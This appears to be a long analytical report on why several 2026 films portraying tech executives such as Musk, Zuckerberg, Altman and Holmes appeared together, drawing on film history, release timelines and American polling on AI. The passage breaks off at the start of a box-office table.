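### Films that nobody makes

*Artificial* and *Musk* have both been released or scheduled for cinemas, *Artificial* on Christmas Day, and all four films found American distributors. This is good evidence that technology money can't suppress every film its owners dislike. A finished film with famous actors is hard to block when its owner is willing to sell and independent companies want to buy. According to TheWrap, if Amazon dropped *Artificial* because of the OpenAI deal, it would be the first time a studio had abandoned a nearly complete film to protect such business interests.

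But the four films are a poor sample for judging influence over what gets made, because they all got far enough to be noticed. When an executive rejects an idea at a first meeting, reporters rarely hear about it. Writers and agents may also stop proposing such films. A talent manager told TheWrap that people would "think twice" about bringing projects to Amazon if it could give no better reason for dropping "Artificial" than the subject matter.

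Amazon spent about $40 million on *Artificial* when OpenAI was still mainly a competitor of the AI company Amazon backed. Dark Horizons put Neon's previous record purchase at $15 million, and even the higher estimate of Neon's offer for *Artificial* would have covered only about half the budget. Neon might therefore never have paid to make the film, though it could afford to buy it after Amazon dropped it. If Rich had first pitched the story after February 2026, Amazon could have declined it in private, and he would have had to find another company able to risk $40 million on a comedy drama about a boardroom dispute.

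Technology companies and their owners have interfered before in what their media businesses produce. Apple ended the comedian Jon Stewart's current-affairs programme before its third season when executives became uncomfortable with his approach to subjects including China and AI. Bezos stopped The Washington Post, which he owns, from endorsing Kamala Harris for president in 2024. Influence can also favour a film. Amazon spent a reported $75 million on a documentary about Melania Trump. Siegler considered that far above the market price and contrasted it with Amazon's treatment of *Artificial*.

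Darren Aronofsky's planned A24 drama about Musk is one possible casualty. Film Stories, citing Page Six, reported uncertainty over the project and some nervousness among the major studios about criticising large technology companies. The film may have stalled for ordinary reasons, as most films in development do. A researcher could test whether technology money makes the difference by comparing the projects rejected by studios with AI investments to those rejected by other studios, but studios do not publish lists of rejected projects.

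## Is the tech-founder villain new, and why did four films arrive together?

Film-makers cast technology founders as villains long before autumn 2026, and journalists had already announced the trend at least three times. The new element is a cluster of films that accuse serving executives, by name, of harming the public. The films came out together mainly because of the awards calendar and Amazon's withdrawal from *Artificial*. Their makers started work between about 2022 and 2025, so they were not all reacting to the events of 2026.

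### Founders on screen, 1999 to 2025

The television film *Pirates of Silicon Valley* (1999) follows the rivalry between Steve Jobs of Apple, played by Noah Wyle, and Bill Gates of Microsoft, played by Anthony Michael Hall. Jobs bullies his staff and refuses to acknowledge his daughter, and Gates sells IBM an operating system he doesn't yet own, so Monica Castillo, writing in The A.V. Club, is too generous in remembering both characters as benevolent. But their ambition is exciting to watch, and the real Jobs was relaxed enough about the film to have Wyle impersonate him on stage at an Apple event that summer.

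*The Social Network* (2010) is harsher. Aaron Sorkin adapted it from Ben Mezrich's book *The Accidental Billionaires*. According to Ynetnews' *Zuckerberg was first* (2025), Mezrich relied mainly on Eduardo Saverin, the friend Mark Zuckerberg betrays in the film, while Zuckerberg refused interviews. Sorkin built the script around two lawsuits by people who wanted more credit for creating Facebook. The film's Zuckerberg therefore hurts friends, fellow students and a girlfriend, and the website is mostly something to fight over.

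Zuckerberg took the film calmly at first. He reportedly brought employees to a screening and appeared beside Jesse Eisenberg, who had played him, on *Saturday Night Live*. In 2014 he admitted he had found it "very hurtful" and complained that the film-makers had made things up about him.

In *The Social Reckoning*, by contrast, the website itself harms people, including some Zuckerberg has never met. That is a bigger change than any difference between Eisenberg's performance and Jeremy Strong's, because viewers can forgive a rude young man more easily than a harmful product.

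Two feature films about Jobs followed his death in 2011. Pandey cites *Jobs* (2013), starring Ashton Kutcher, as an example of the older films that celebrated founders. *Steve Jobs* (2015), written by Sorkin and starring Michael Fassbender, is harder to classify. Castillo groups it with the "breathless" biopics, but Coyle (2023), in *Tech bros are Hollywood’s latest super villains*, calls it a critical portrait and lists it among films with technology villains. Ynetnews describes its Jobs as a man who turns on his friends but inspires people and loves his daughter. Writers can cite the same film as evidence that Hollywood still admired founders or that it had stopped, so they have a lot of freedom in dating the change.

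Screenwriters were much freer with invented founders, who cannot sue. In the thriller *Antitrust* (2001), a software billionaire who resembles Gates has programmers killed for their code. Nathan Bateman, the villain of *Ex Machina* (2014), runs a search-engine company and builds humanlike robots with data he has taken illegally from the public, then imprisons and abuses them. In *The Circle* (2017), Tom Hanks plays the friendlier head of a social media company, who presents the end of privacy as a gift to humanity.

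*Glass Onion* (2022) also ridiculed its villain. Miles Bron, a billionaire played by Edward Norton, is a murderer promoting a dangerous new fuel, but the detective's main discovery is that he is also an idiot. Many viewers thought Bron was based on Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, but the director, Rian Johnson, had written the script before the purchase. He called the resemblance a "horrible, horrible accident", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Elon Musk used to be a movie hero. Now he’s the villain*, though he admitted using general features of technology billionaires. A film that seems to respond to the news at its release may have been written before that news happened.

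In early 2022, three American television series about real founders started within three weeks of each other. *Super Pumped* was about Travis Kalanick of the ride-hailing company Uber, *The Dropout* about Elizabeth Holmes, and *WeCrashed* about Adam and Rebekah Neumann of the office-rental company WeWork. By then investors had pushed out Kalanick and Adam Neumann, and a jury had convicted Holmes. The writers could treat each story as finished and each downfall as a punishment.

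The technology billionaires in 2025's films were fictional again. Nicholas Hoult's Lex Luthor, the villain in that year's *Superman*, is a technology magnate with large government contracts. Hoult denied basing him on Musk but said he had listened to an audiobook about Musk while preparing. In *Mountainhead*, a television film by Jesse Armstrong, three technology billionaires relax with a less wealthy friend at his mountain lodge while fake videos made with one billionaire's AI tools set off violence around the world. Armstrong wrote, filmed and released it in about six months, which shows that film-makers can respond quickly to current events.

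Founders also had a hero on screen. Mark Fergus, a co-writer of *Iron Man* (2008), said Musk was an inspiration for Tony Stark, the inventor who saves the world in a flying suit. Musk appeared as himself in the sequel. Stephen Cave, a Cambridge researcher on the ethics of AI, said in a University of Cambridge article that Musk and others had deliberately modelled their "genius" personas on characters like Stark. If he is right, the films *Musk* and *Artificial* attack an image that earlier films helped create.

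### The same announcement in 2023

In his Associated Press article of March 2023, written the week before the Oscars, Coyle argued that Silicon Valley had become Hollywood's best source of villains since Soviet Russia. He named about a dozen examples, including *Glass Onion*, *Ex Machina* and the three series of 2022. He attributed the trend, much as journalists did in 2026, to people's fear of technology's reach and distrust of the men who controlled it.

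Other outlets made the same claim in 2025. Fast Company Middle East described how Musk went from being the model for Iron Man to being the model for Lex Luthor. That autumn, on the fifteenth anniversary of *The Social Network*, Ynetnews called the "tech bro" the new screen villain and the successor to the gangster. Musk had already complained on Twitter in 2022 that Hollywood never wrote about a start-up whose chief executive wasn't "a dweeb and/or evil".

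These earlier articles weaken any explanation of autumn 2026 that applies equally to 2023. General distrust of technology companies can explain why screenwriters keep returning to the subject, but not why four films arrived in one season, because that distrust also existed in seasons without such a cluster.

Most of the features that seemed new in 2026 also had precedents. Films had used founders' real names since *Pirates of Silicon Valley* in 1999, when Gates and Jobs were running their companies, and Zuckerberg was running his when *The Social Network* came out in 2010. Several television series portrayed real founders in 2022. But these earlier works treated executives who were still in charge fairly lightly, and the harshest were about founders who had already fallen from power. *The Social Reckoning*, *Artificial* and parts of *Musk* are hostile to people who are still in charge. *You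 Can See Everything* has more in common with the 2022 series.

The executives have also become more powerful. Facebook had about half a billion users when *The Social Network* came out in 2010. NPR's *Aaron Sorkin warns of Facebook's recklessness in 'The Social Reckoning'* (2026) puts the company's users at about three billion. Even if Hollywood's opinion of Zuckerberg had stayed the same, a film-maker who wanted to show him harming the public would have had far more material in 2026 than in 2010.

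### What researchers have counted

Writers of trend articles choose their examples, so a count of films picked by a fixed rule would be better evidence. The closest study, *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023), started with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. AI appeared in 142 of them, and 86 of those showed or mentioned AI makers, 116 in total.

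The researchers focused mainly on gender. Only nine of the 116 makers were female, including an emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. The researchers classed 38 makers as geniuses, all but one of them male. In 19 films, a male creator fulfilled a desire by building a humanlike AI, for example to replace a dead relative or serve as an ideal lover.

A corporation had produced the AI in 32 of the 86 films, compared with ten for the armed forces. Corporate AI was therefore a common subject well before 2026, but in ten of the 32 corporate films nobody in particular was in charge of the AI, so viewers had no individual to blame.

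Cave and colleagues did not record whether the makers were villains, and their sample ends in 2020. Genius can't stand in for villainy, since Bateman and Stark are both geniuses but only Bateman is a villain. A researcher could check, for each maker in the same 86 films, whether his choices cause the harm and whether the film presents him as someone to condemn. Extending the sample to 2026 would then show whether such characters had become more common or only better known.

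Siegler thinks the four films have moved on from killer robots to target "Dr. Frankenstein, not his monster". The interviews in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* give this some support. The experts mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other story, and felt that such stories combined evil machines with "invisible programmers". But about three in five of the AI films in the Cambridge figures had a maker, which suggests that makers seemed invisible partly because people mostly remembered the robot.

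Distrust of inventors is also much older than the computer. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science-fiction films, traces the stereotype of the mad scientist, working alone on secret and dangerous research, back to medieval alchemists. The study found that the bioengineers partly fit the stereotype. The technology founder departs from it too, because he has investors, employees and a publicity department. His power comes from an organisation, so he descends as much from the wicked businessman as from the mad scientist.

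Complaints about wicked businessmen also go back decades. In 1981 the Media Institute, a Washington think tank sympathetic to business, published *Crooks, Conmen and Clowns*, a study of American prime-time television. It reported that about two in three businessmen in its sample were portrayed as foolish, greedy or criminal. The institute had an interest in finding bias, and television comedies mock people in every profession, but the study is still evidence that hostility to executives predates the AI boom.

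### When each film began

| Film | Work under way by | Main filming | When its place in autumn 2026 was settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk* | Early March 2023, and for several months before | Over several years; the film covers events into 2025 | By September 2026 |
| *You Can See Everything* | Spring 2023 | The 34 days before Holmes went to prison in May 2023, with some later material | By September 2026 |
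| *The Social Reckoning* | April 2024 | From autumn 2025 | September 2025 |
| *Artificial* | June 2025, with a script already written | July to October 2025 | After Neon bought it on 30 June 2026 |

Alex Gibney announced *Musk* on 6 March 2023, and Coyle reported the next day that Gibney was already several months into the work. He must therefore have started around the time Musk bought Twitter, in October 2022, before Musk spent heavily on Donald Trump's election or led the Department of Government Efficiency.

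The Holmes film has an even firmer starting date, because the directors had to film her before she went to prison. Bell (2026), in *A new Elizabeth Holmes documentary from Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim*, reported that they filmed her in 2023, and Prada (2026), in *Everything We Know About Nathan Fielder’s Secret Elizabeth Holmes Documentary*, narrowed this to her last 34 days of freedom. The timing of the filming depended on a court's schedule and had little to do with public opinion.

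Sorkin said in April 2024 that he was writing about Facebook and the Capitol riot. By the end of September 2025, the title, main cast and October 2026 release date were public, so Sony had picked the date a year ahead.

*Artificial* moved fastest. Morris (2025) reported on 9 June 2025, in *Amazon’s MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman*, that the project was in development but nobody had signed a deal. Simon Rich had already written the script, which TheWrap's *Luca Guadagnino Logs Onto AI Comedy ‘Artificial’ at Amazon MGM* described as a comedic drama. The film was shot between July and October, according to Rova, a New Zealand media site.

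Luca Guadagnino was available to direct *Artificial* partly by luck. He had been due to shoot *Sgt. Rock*, a war film based on a comic book, that summer, but it was delayed by a year. Dark Horizons' *Garfield, Barbaro Up For Guadagnino’s “Artificial”* reported that he was moving quickly to find something else to shoot in the meantime. Without that gap, *Artificial* might have had a different director or come out later.

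### Can films begun in 2023 reflect the mood of 2026?

These films could not have been started in response to events in 2026, but distrust of technology companies was already widespread. Coyle cited a Quinnipiac poll from early 2023 in which 70 per cent of Americans thought social media companies did more harm than good. By then, directors looking for a powerful and divisive subject had several options, including Musk, who had just taken over Twitter, and OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT in November 2022.

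A film can also change a great deal after work on it begins. Gibney kept working through the 2024 election and the cuts to the federal government, and those events became a large part of *Musk*. The finished documentary may be much angrier than the one he announced, although he had the idea before those events. Fielder and Oppenheim could also decide in 2025 or 2026 which parts of what Holmes did in 2023 to use.

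*Artificial* may have changed most. A source familiar with Amazon's thinking said the film had turned out darker than Rich's script. If so, it would have become darker during 2025 and the first half of 2026. Guadagnino may have been responding to growing fear of AI. He may also have made a dark film because he often does, such as the cannibal romance *Bones and All* and his remake of the horror film *Suspiria*.

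Distributors can respond to the public mood more easily than directors can. Neon bought *Artificial* in June 2026, when it could already see how people felt about AI companies, and chose to release it within six months. The public mood therefore explains how companies sold the films more convincingly than it explains why anyone made them. It may also explain why journalists so readily grouped the films together.

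### Chance, Oscars and Amazon

Siegler's comparison with the two asteroid films of 1998, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, suggests that the cluster might be a coincidence. Such pairs are often not entirely accidental, because scripts and rumours circulate among studios and one company may hurry to beat another. The technology films, however, show no sign of a race. Amazon planned to hold *Artificial* until early 2027 to keep it away from *The Social Reckoning*, which suggests that it saw the resemblance as a commercial problem.

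The awards calendar is a good explanation for the autumn release dates. Distributors like to introduce serious dramas and documentaries at Venice, Telluride or New York, then release them in the last months of the year, when Oscar voters are paying attention. A film must normally play in American cinemas during the calendar year to qualify for the next Oscars. *The Social Network* opened on 1 October 2010 and won Sorkin an Oscar, and Sony gave his new film almost the same slot. Any four ambitious films finished in 2026 would probably have come out between September and December, whatever their subjects.

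Chance played a larger part in all four films being ready in the same year, which the calendar does not explain. Two were documentaries that took more than three years, and their makers could have finished either one earlier or later. *Artificial* joined the group only because Amazon sold it. None of the other three films is mainly about AI.

The People's Movies' *Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial Dropped By Amazon MGM* reports instead that people originally expected the film to play at festivals in 2026 and open that autumn. Amazon may have had such a plan and abandoned it before May, when Page Six reported the 2027 date. The Page Six report is more specific and predates the row over the film's sale. But if Amazon did once intend an autumn release, the sale restored an old date, and it was a little less accidental that the four films arrived together.

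At least half a dozen films about famous technology figures were in development over a few years, so several were likely to come out close together at some point. Ocula's *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?* lists two that appear to have stalled, Darren Aronofsky's drama about Musk and a film by Ben Affleck and Matt Damon about the investor Peter Thiel. People also remember a year with several such films better than the years with only one.

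### Sorkin's second thoughts

Siegler suggested that Sorkin directed *The Social Reckoning* to atone for making Zuckerberg too appealing in the first film. Sorkin's own account is less remorseful. *The Social Network was a cautionary tale, says Aaron Sorkin*, on the British site Film News, reports that he meant the earlier film as a warning and thinks audiences did not take it as he had expected, which implies that some viewers misunderstood him. But he had encouraged a friendlier view of Zuckerberg by praising him in an acceptance speech during the 2011 awards season.

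The A.V. Club's *Mark Zuckerberg stopped being compelling when Aaron Sorkin decided he was tragic* (2026) argues that Sorkin uses the new film to dispute the part of himself that once admired Zuckerberg. This would help explain why Strong's Zuckerberg is so much colder than Eisenberg's. In *Aaron Sorkin’s ‘The Social Reckoning’ Is Obsessed With Mark Zuckerberg*, Sampson (2026), a lecturer in digital communication at the University of Essex, calls the change a mutation from awkward nerd to sinister billionaire. He thinks Sorkin's fixation on the man sometimes hides the worse problem of how social media companies make their money.

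But regret cannot fully explain even this film. Sorkin told Taylor (2026), in *Aaron Sorkin Insists ‘The Social Reckoning’ Is Not a Sequel*, that he does not regard it as a sequel. He had also wanted David Fincher to direct it, and called himself the "second choice" in *Aaron Sorkin was 'second choice' to direct The Social Reckoning*. If Sorkin had mainly wanted to correct his old film, he would have had less reason to want the same director for the new one. The Facebook Files gave him a simpler motive, since their whistleblower, reporter and secret documents were close to a ready-made Sorkin plot.

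Sorkin's change of heart may explain the tone of his film, but it does not explain why Gibney, Fielder and Guadagnino made theirs.

### Hollywood's own quarrel with AI

By 2023, film workers had a personal reason to dislike AI companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the writers' and actors' strikes that year lasted so long partly because of AI. The strikers won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting, and rules requiring studios to get an actor's consent and pay them when copying their likeness. The dispute resumed in autumn 2025, when OpenAI released Sora 2, which could imitate well-known characters. TheWrap reported that Sean Astin, the president of the actors' union, said OpenAI's approach to copyright threatened the economic foundation of the industry. CAA, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, accused OpenAI of dismissing creators' rights.

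The dates fit *Artificial* best. Rich wrote the script after the strikes, when AI already frightened him. In 2023 he helped edit *I Am Code*, a book of poems generated by an OpenAI model, and published an essay in TIME about how the model's jokes gave him nightmares. OpenAI released Sora 2 as Guadagnino was finishing filming, too late to influence the script. It could still have affected his editing, and it probably made colleagues in the industry more eager to see the film.

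The quarrel does little to explain the other films. Gibney was working on *Musk* before the strikes began. Holmes sold blood tests and had no part in the dispute, so Steven Zeitchik's description of the film about her as Hollywood's revenge reflects his mood when he watched it more than Fielder's motives. Sorkin's complaint that Facebook chose growth over safety does not depend on the existence of chatbots.

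Calling the writers' and actors' side "Hollywood" is also misleading, because they may resent AI companies while the people who finance films are signing contracts with those companies. The Week's *Google* reported that deals like A24's with Google DeepMind had made both viewers and film workers uneasy.

That division is older than AI. Larry Ribstein, an American law professor, argued in *Wall Street and Vine* that film-makers tend to portray financiers and large corporations unfavorably because they resent relying on their money. By his reasoning, technology companies became more likely targets once they started buying studios and paying for films. Amazon owned the studio that commissioned *Artificial*, and Rich and Guadagnino used its money to make a film about a man who puts growth ahead of everything else.

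## What do people think of AI companies and the people who run them?

The public's reasons to resent technology companies are partly different from those of Hollywood's writers and directors. In polls from 2026, most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to keep it under control, though a growing number use it. More people dislike Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg than like them, but about a third of American adults do not know who Sam Altman is. The films therefore broadly fit the public mood, but that is not enough to show that they reflect it.

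### AI as a technology

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, less than two weeks before *The Social Reckoning* opened. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, according to the Associated Press's own story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

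Other pollsters found similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent of respondents chose "too quickly" in February and only 2 per cent chose "too slowly". A YouGov poll for The Economist in early May put the "too quickly" figure at 71 per cent. These numbers do not form a trend, because the pollsters gave people different answers to choose from. Pew let people say they were not sure, for example, and 16 per cent did.

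Concern about AI has been high but almost flat for three years. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned and 9 per cent were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026), compared with 50 and 10 per cent a year earlier. The large change came much earlier, when the concerned share rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent by the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

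Favourability ratings give a milder picture. In *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), Navigator Research reported that 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October and 45 per cent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier. Navigator advises progressive campaigns and had no obvious reason to flatter the AI industry. The shift may be partly chance, but public opinion of AI was at least not collapsing as the films arrived. The result does not contradict AP-NORC's, since a person can find a chatbot useful and still want its makers to slow down.

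Polls differ on how far the parties are divided over the pace of AI development. In AP-NORC's survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) had found 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans giving that answer, a gap of five points. Donald Trump has argued against slowing AI down because China might catch up, and some Republicans may have come to agree with him. The difference between the polls could also come from how the two organisations recruit and question people.

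The evidence on age is also less clear than headlines about angry young people suggest. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked people to rate AI on a scale from very positive to very negative. Among those aged 18 to 29, 53 per cent were negative and 9 per cent positive, compared with 32 and 21 per cent among those over 65. But the youngest group included only 222 people, so its results could be off by several points.

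In two 2026 polls, most adults of every age expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the polls differed on whether younger or older people were more pessimistic. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that seven in ten Americans expected job losses, and that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. CBS News (2026) and YouGov questioned 2,064 adults in May and found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

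Concern about AI is unusually high in the United States. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 per cent across the countries and only 16 per cent in South Korea. Hollywood earns much of its money abroad, so a studio choosing films only to match its audience's fears would have found those fears much weaker in some markets.

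### AI companies

People can distrust a company while liking its product, so surveys need to ask about the two separately. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

Complaints about the industry's power are even more common. In a YouGov poll of around 1,200 adults in summer 2026, 71 per cent thought that large technology companies had too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller technology companies, paid for the poll and had an interest in that result. The question also measures something narrower than dislike, because someone may admire Google and still think it has too much power.

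Opinion of the companies has divided along party lines. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios (2026) reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026 and had also widened for Meta, X and the chipmaker Nvidia. At least for these companies, the historian Margaret O'Mara's picture of a country that has fallen out of love with technology therefore describes Democrats better than Republicans.

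Some hostility to the industry is about data centres rather than chatbots or the character of the people who make them. More than 60 per cent of Americans in an Annenberg survey opposed building AI data centres in their own area, according to Common Dreams (2026), a left-wing news site. A resident may object to the noise, the electricity prices or the loss of farmland without having any view of OpenAI.

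### Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg

The best evidence on how well people know these executives is a Verasight poll of 2,000 adults, conducted between 21 and 23 April 2026. Respondents rated how favourable or unfavourable their opinion was of each executive on a list, or said they were not familiar with the person. Verasight reported the results in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) and, on the head of Anthropic, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026).

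| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Not familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| Sam Altman | 18% | 28% | 24% | 31% |
| Dario Amodei | 12% | 13% | 24% | 50% |

More than half of American adults had no opinion of Altman, either because they did not know him or because they felt neutral. Roughly six in ten of those with an opinion viewed him unfavourably, about the same share as for Musk. But 35 per cent of all adults had a very unfavourable view of Musk, compared with 17 per cent for Altman.

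Verasight may have overstated how many people recognise Altman, because it printed "OpenAI" beside his name. YouGov's undated profile, *Sam Altman*, reports that 57 per cent of Americans have heard of him, and another undated YouGov reading gives 46 per cent. YouGov's figure for Musk is 96 per cent. But Altman is probably better known now than he was in April, when Verasight ran its survey, because the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began soon afterwards and Amazon dropped *Artificial* two months later, and both events put him in the news.

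Altman is less famous than Musk, so *Artificial* can do more to shape opinion of its subject than Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk* can. Nearly everyone who buys a ticket for *Musk* already has a view of him from years of news about rockets, cars, Twitter and Trump. Some people who see *Artificial* will have no earlier impression of Altman to compare with Andrew Garfield's performance. They may be a small part of the audience, since people who choose a drama about OpenAI's board probably know more about Altman than the average adult does.

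Musk's reputation has worsened. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38 per cent of Americans viewed him favourably and 58 per cent unfavourably in January 2026, compared with 42 and 54 per cent a year earlier. Napolitan News Service (2026), which polls registered voters, found that his ratings went from 47 per cent favourable and 45 per cent unfavourable in June 2025 to 42 and 48 per cent in June 2026. Each change is small enough to be partly chance, but the two pollsters used different samples and both found a decline before *Musk* premiered.

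*How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reports a Pew survey from early 2025 in which two-thirds of Americans viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably, compared with 54 per cent for Musk. Most Republicans viewed Musk favourably and most Democrats unfavourably, whereas majorities of both parties disliked Zuckerberg. That makes Zuckerberg a safer villain for a studio, which can condemn him without offending half the country, though Aaron Sorkin gave up some of that advantage by setting his film's climax at the Capitol riot.

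A poll in August 2026 appeared to show much stronger feeling among young people. For the business channel CNBC, the research company Generation Lab asked 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine technology executives. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 31 per cent trusted Altman on AI, 30 per cent trusted Musk and 29 per cent trusted Zuckerberg. With a sample of this size, those differences are too small to rank the three men.

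The poll asked about trust, and people can distrust a businessman without hating him, though Wilkins (2026) took the results as evidence of loathing in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*. More than two-thirds of respondents also distrusted Amodei, whom half of all adults could not identify in April. Even if young people follow AI more closely, some of them were probably judging his job rather than him. Distrust of this kind would apply to almost anyone who ran an AI company, so it is weak evidence that the public has singled out the men in these films.

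People also judge an executive's arguments separately from the executive. In YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 54 per cent agreed with Altman's statement that AI will change jobs the way earlier technologies did, three times the share who viewed him favourably in Verasight's survey.

### Rules for AI

Support for regulating AI is broader than dislike of any executive. In AP-NORC's September survey, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but differed on the environment and competition with other countries.

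Hardly anyone would call human control unimportant, and questions like these don't require respondents to give anything up for it. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. That is better evidence of a real preference, though respondents still did not have to decide which rules they wanted or who would pay for them.

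They have little faith in the politicians who would write the rules. Labow reports that 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. On the same issue, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither party.

### More users, but not more fans

Americans are using AI more at work despite their worries about it. The share who never used it at work fell from 58 per cent in April 2025 to 45 per cent that November, according to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, the research institute behind the AP-NORC polls. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent. The 55 per cent who used AI at work in November include occasional users, so that figure doesn't measure how much people depend on it.

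Personal use has grown quickly too. In April 2025, 51 per cent of adults told NORC they never used AI for personal activities. By November that share had fallen to 38 per cent, and the share using it daily had risen from 14 to 21 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that roughly one in four Americans used a chatbot every day by early 2026.

According to *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*, a summary of the same Pew survey on the news site AInauten, two-thirds of adults under 30 used chatbots, and 48 per cent of that age group expected AI to have a negative effect on society. The summary also reports that chatbot use among all adults rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, but Pew changed the wording of its question between those years, so the true increase may be larger or smaller.

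Many people who use AI also dislike or distrust it. In Annenberg's figures, heavy users were more positive about AI than everyone else, but even among them more rated it negatively (34 per cent) than positively (23 per cent). In a February survey by YouGov (2026), 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 58 per cent had little or no trust in it, so at least a fifth must be in both groups.

People can fear AI and still use it without being inconsistent. An employee may use it because a manager expects it or because colleagues who use it finish sooner. The benefit is immediate and personal, while one person stopping would not prevent the harms people fear, such as mass unemployment. Verasight's researchers, quoted in Fortune by Angelo (2026), described Americans as "using AI while quietly wondering if they should". Still, figures on use are a useful check on the angrier headlines, because giving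 a hostile answer in a poll takes little effort and may not lead to any change in behaviour.

### Do the films reflect public opinion?

Pandey wrote in Axios that Hollywood was reflecting "the public's growing disillusionment with the tech industry", and other journalists made similar claims. Many Americans are disillusioned, according to polls, but whether disillusionment is growing depends on what people are asked. Musk's ratings have fallen, and Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on OpenAI, but concern about AI is where it was in 2023. It is harder to show that the films reflect this mood.

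A slate of films is evidence of what a small number of film-makers, financiers and distributors thought would sell or win prizes. Sony had a good reason to make *The Social Reckoning* regardless of the polls, because *The Social Network* had earned more than $220 million worldwide and won three Oscars. A film can also do well without most of the public agreeing with it, if it pleases a minority that cares a great deal about its subject. Three million ticket buyers would be a respectable audience for a drama about a boardroom, and they would be less than one per cent of Americans.

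The films' subjects also match the polls poorly. Studio executives who wanted to exploit public hostility would hardly have started with Altman, because so many people did not know who he was. The films don't deal much with what worries people most. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagined driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway and taking his job. None of the four films is about someone like him. *Artificial* comes closest to the polls in expressing the fear that nobody is keeping AI under control.

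The journalists' inference is still somewhat persuasive. Distributors try to judge what audiences will accept, and a harsh film about a man most people admired would be harder to sell. Widespread distrust probably made it easier to fund and advertise these films. On this view, public opinion was one of several conditions that allowed the films to be made, which is a weaker claim than Pandey's.

Agreement between films and polls would not show that one caused the other, because both could be responses to the same news. ChatGPT's release alarmed the public and gave screenwriters a subject. Musk lost support over his work for the Trump administration, which also gave Gibney new material. Axios argued that the trial of Musk's lawsuit had entrenched a fear that money, power and personal rivalry drove the leaders of AI companies. Axios did not measure that effect, but both voters and film critics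 had access to the testimony.

News can turn people against AI companies and their leaders even when films play no part. In May 2026 Axios (2026) described an "AI hate wave" and attributed it to worries about jobs, electricity prices, inequality and the environment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his personal conduct, and the company later reinstated him. At the end of November, Americans were about twice as likely to call that decision a bad idea as a good one, according to YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026). None of the four films is about Huang.

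The four films had their first public showings in September and October, so they cannot have produced the opinions recorded in most of these polls, which Pew, Verasight and Quinnipiac conducted between January and June. Public opinion may have influenced the films, but establishing that would require other evidence, such as a financier's account of approving a film because of the public mood. The films alone are not enough, especially as work on them began years apart.

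The history of *Artificial* is the closest thing to a test so far, and it counts against a simple link between public concern about AI and studios' support for films about it. Public concern barely changed between the summer of 2025, when Amazon was paying for the film, and June 2026, when Amazon gave it up. In between, Amazon became one of OpenAI's largest investors.

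## Did audiences go, and can films like these change minds?

More Americans dislike Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk than like them, but very few people paid to watch films about either man. *The Social Reckoning* flopped, and *Musk* left most cinemas a week after its nationwide release. *You Can See Everything*, about Elizabeth Holmes, was the hit, and had grossed almost $97 million in North America by early December. Studies of earlier films suggest that viewers' opinions do shift, but usually only slightly and often not for long.

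### Ticket sales

| Film | Start of the North American release | Latest known total in North America | Rough number of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Reckoning* | $5.5 million from 2,606 cinemas in its first weekend | $5.5 million by 11 October | 460,000 |
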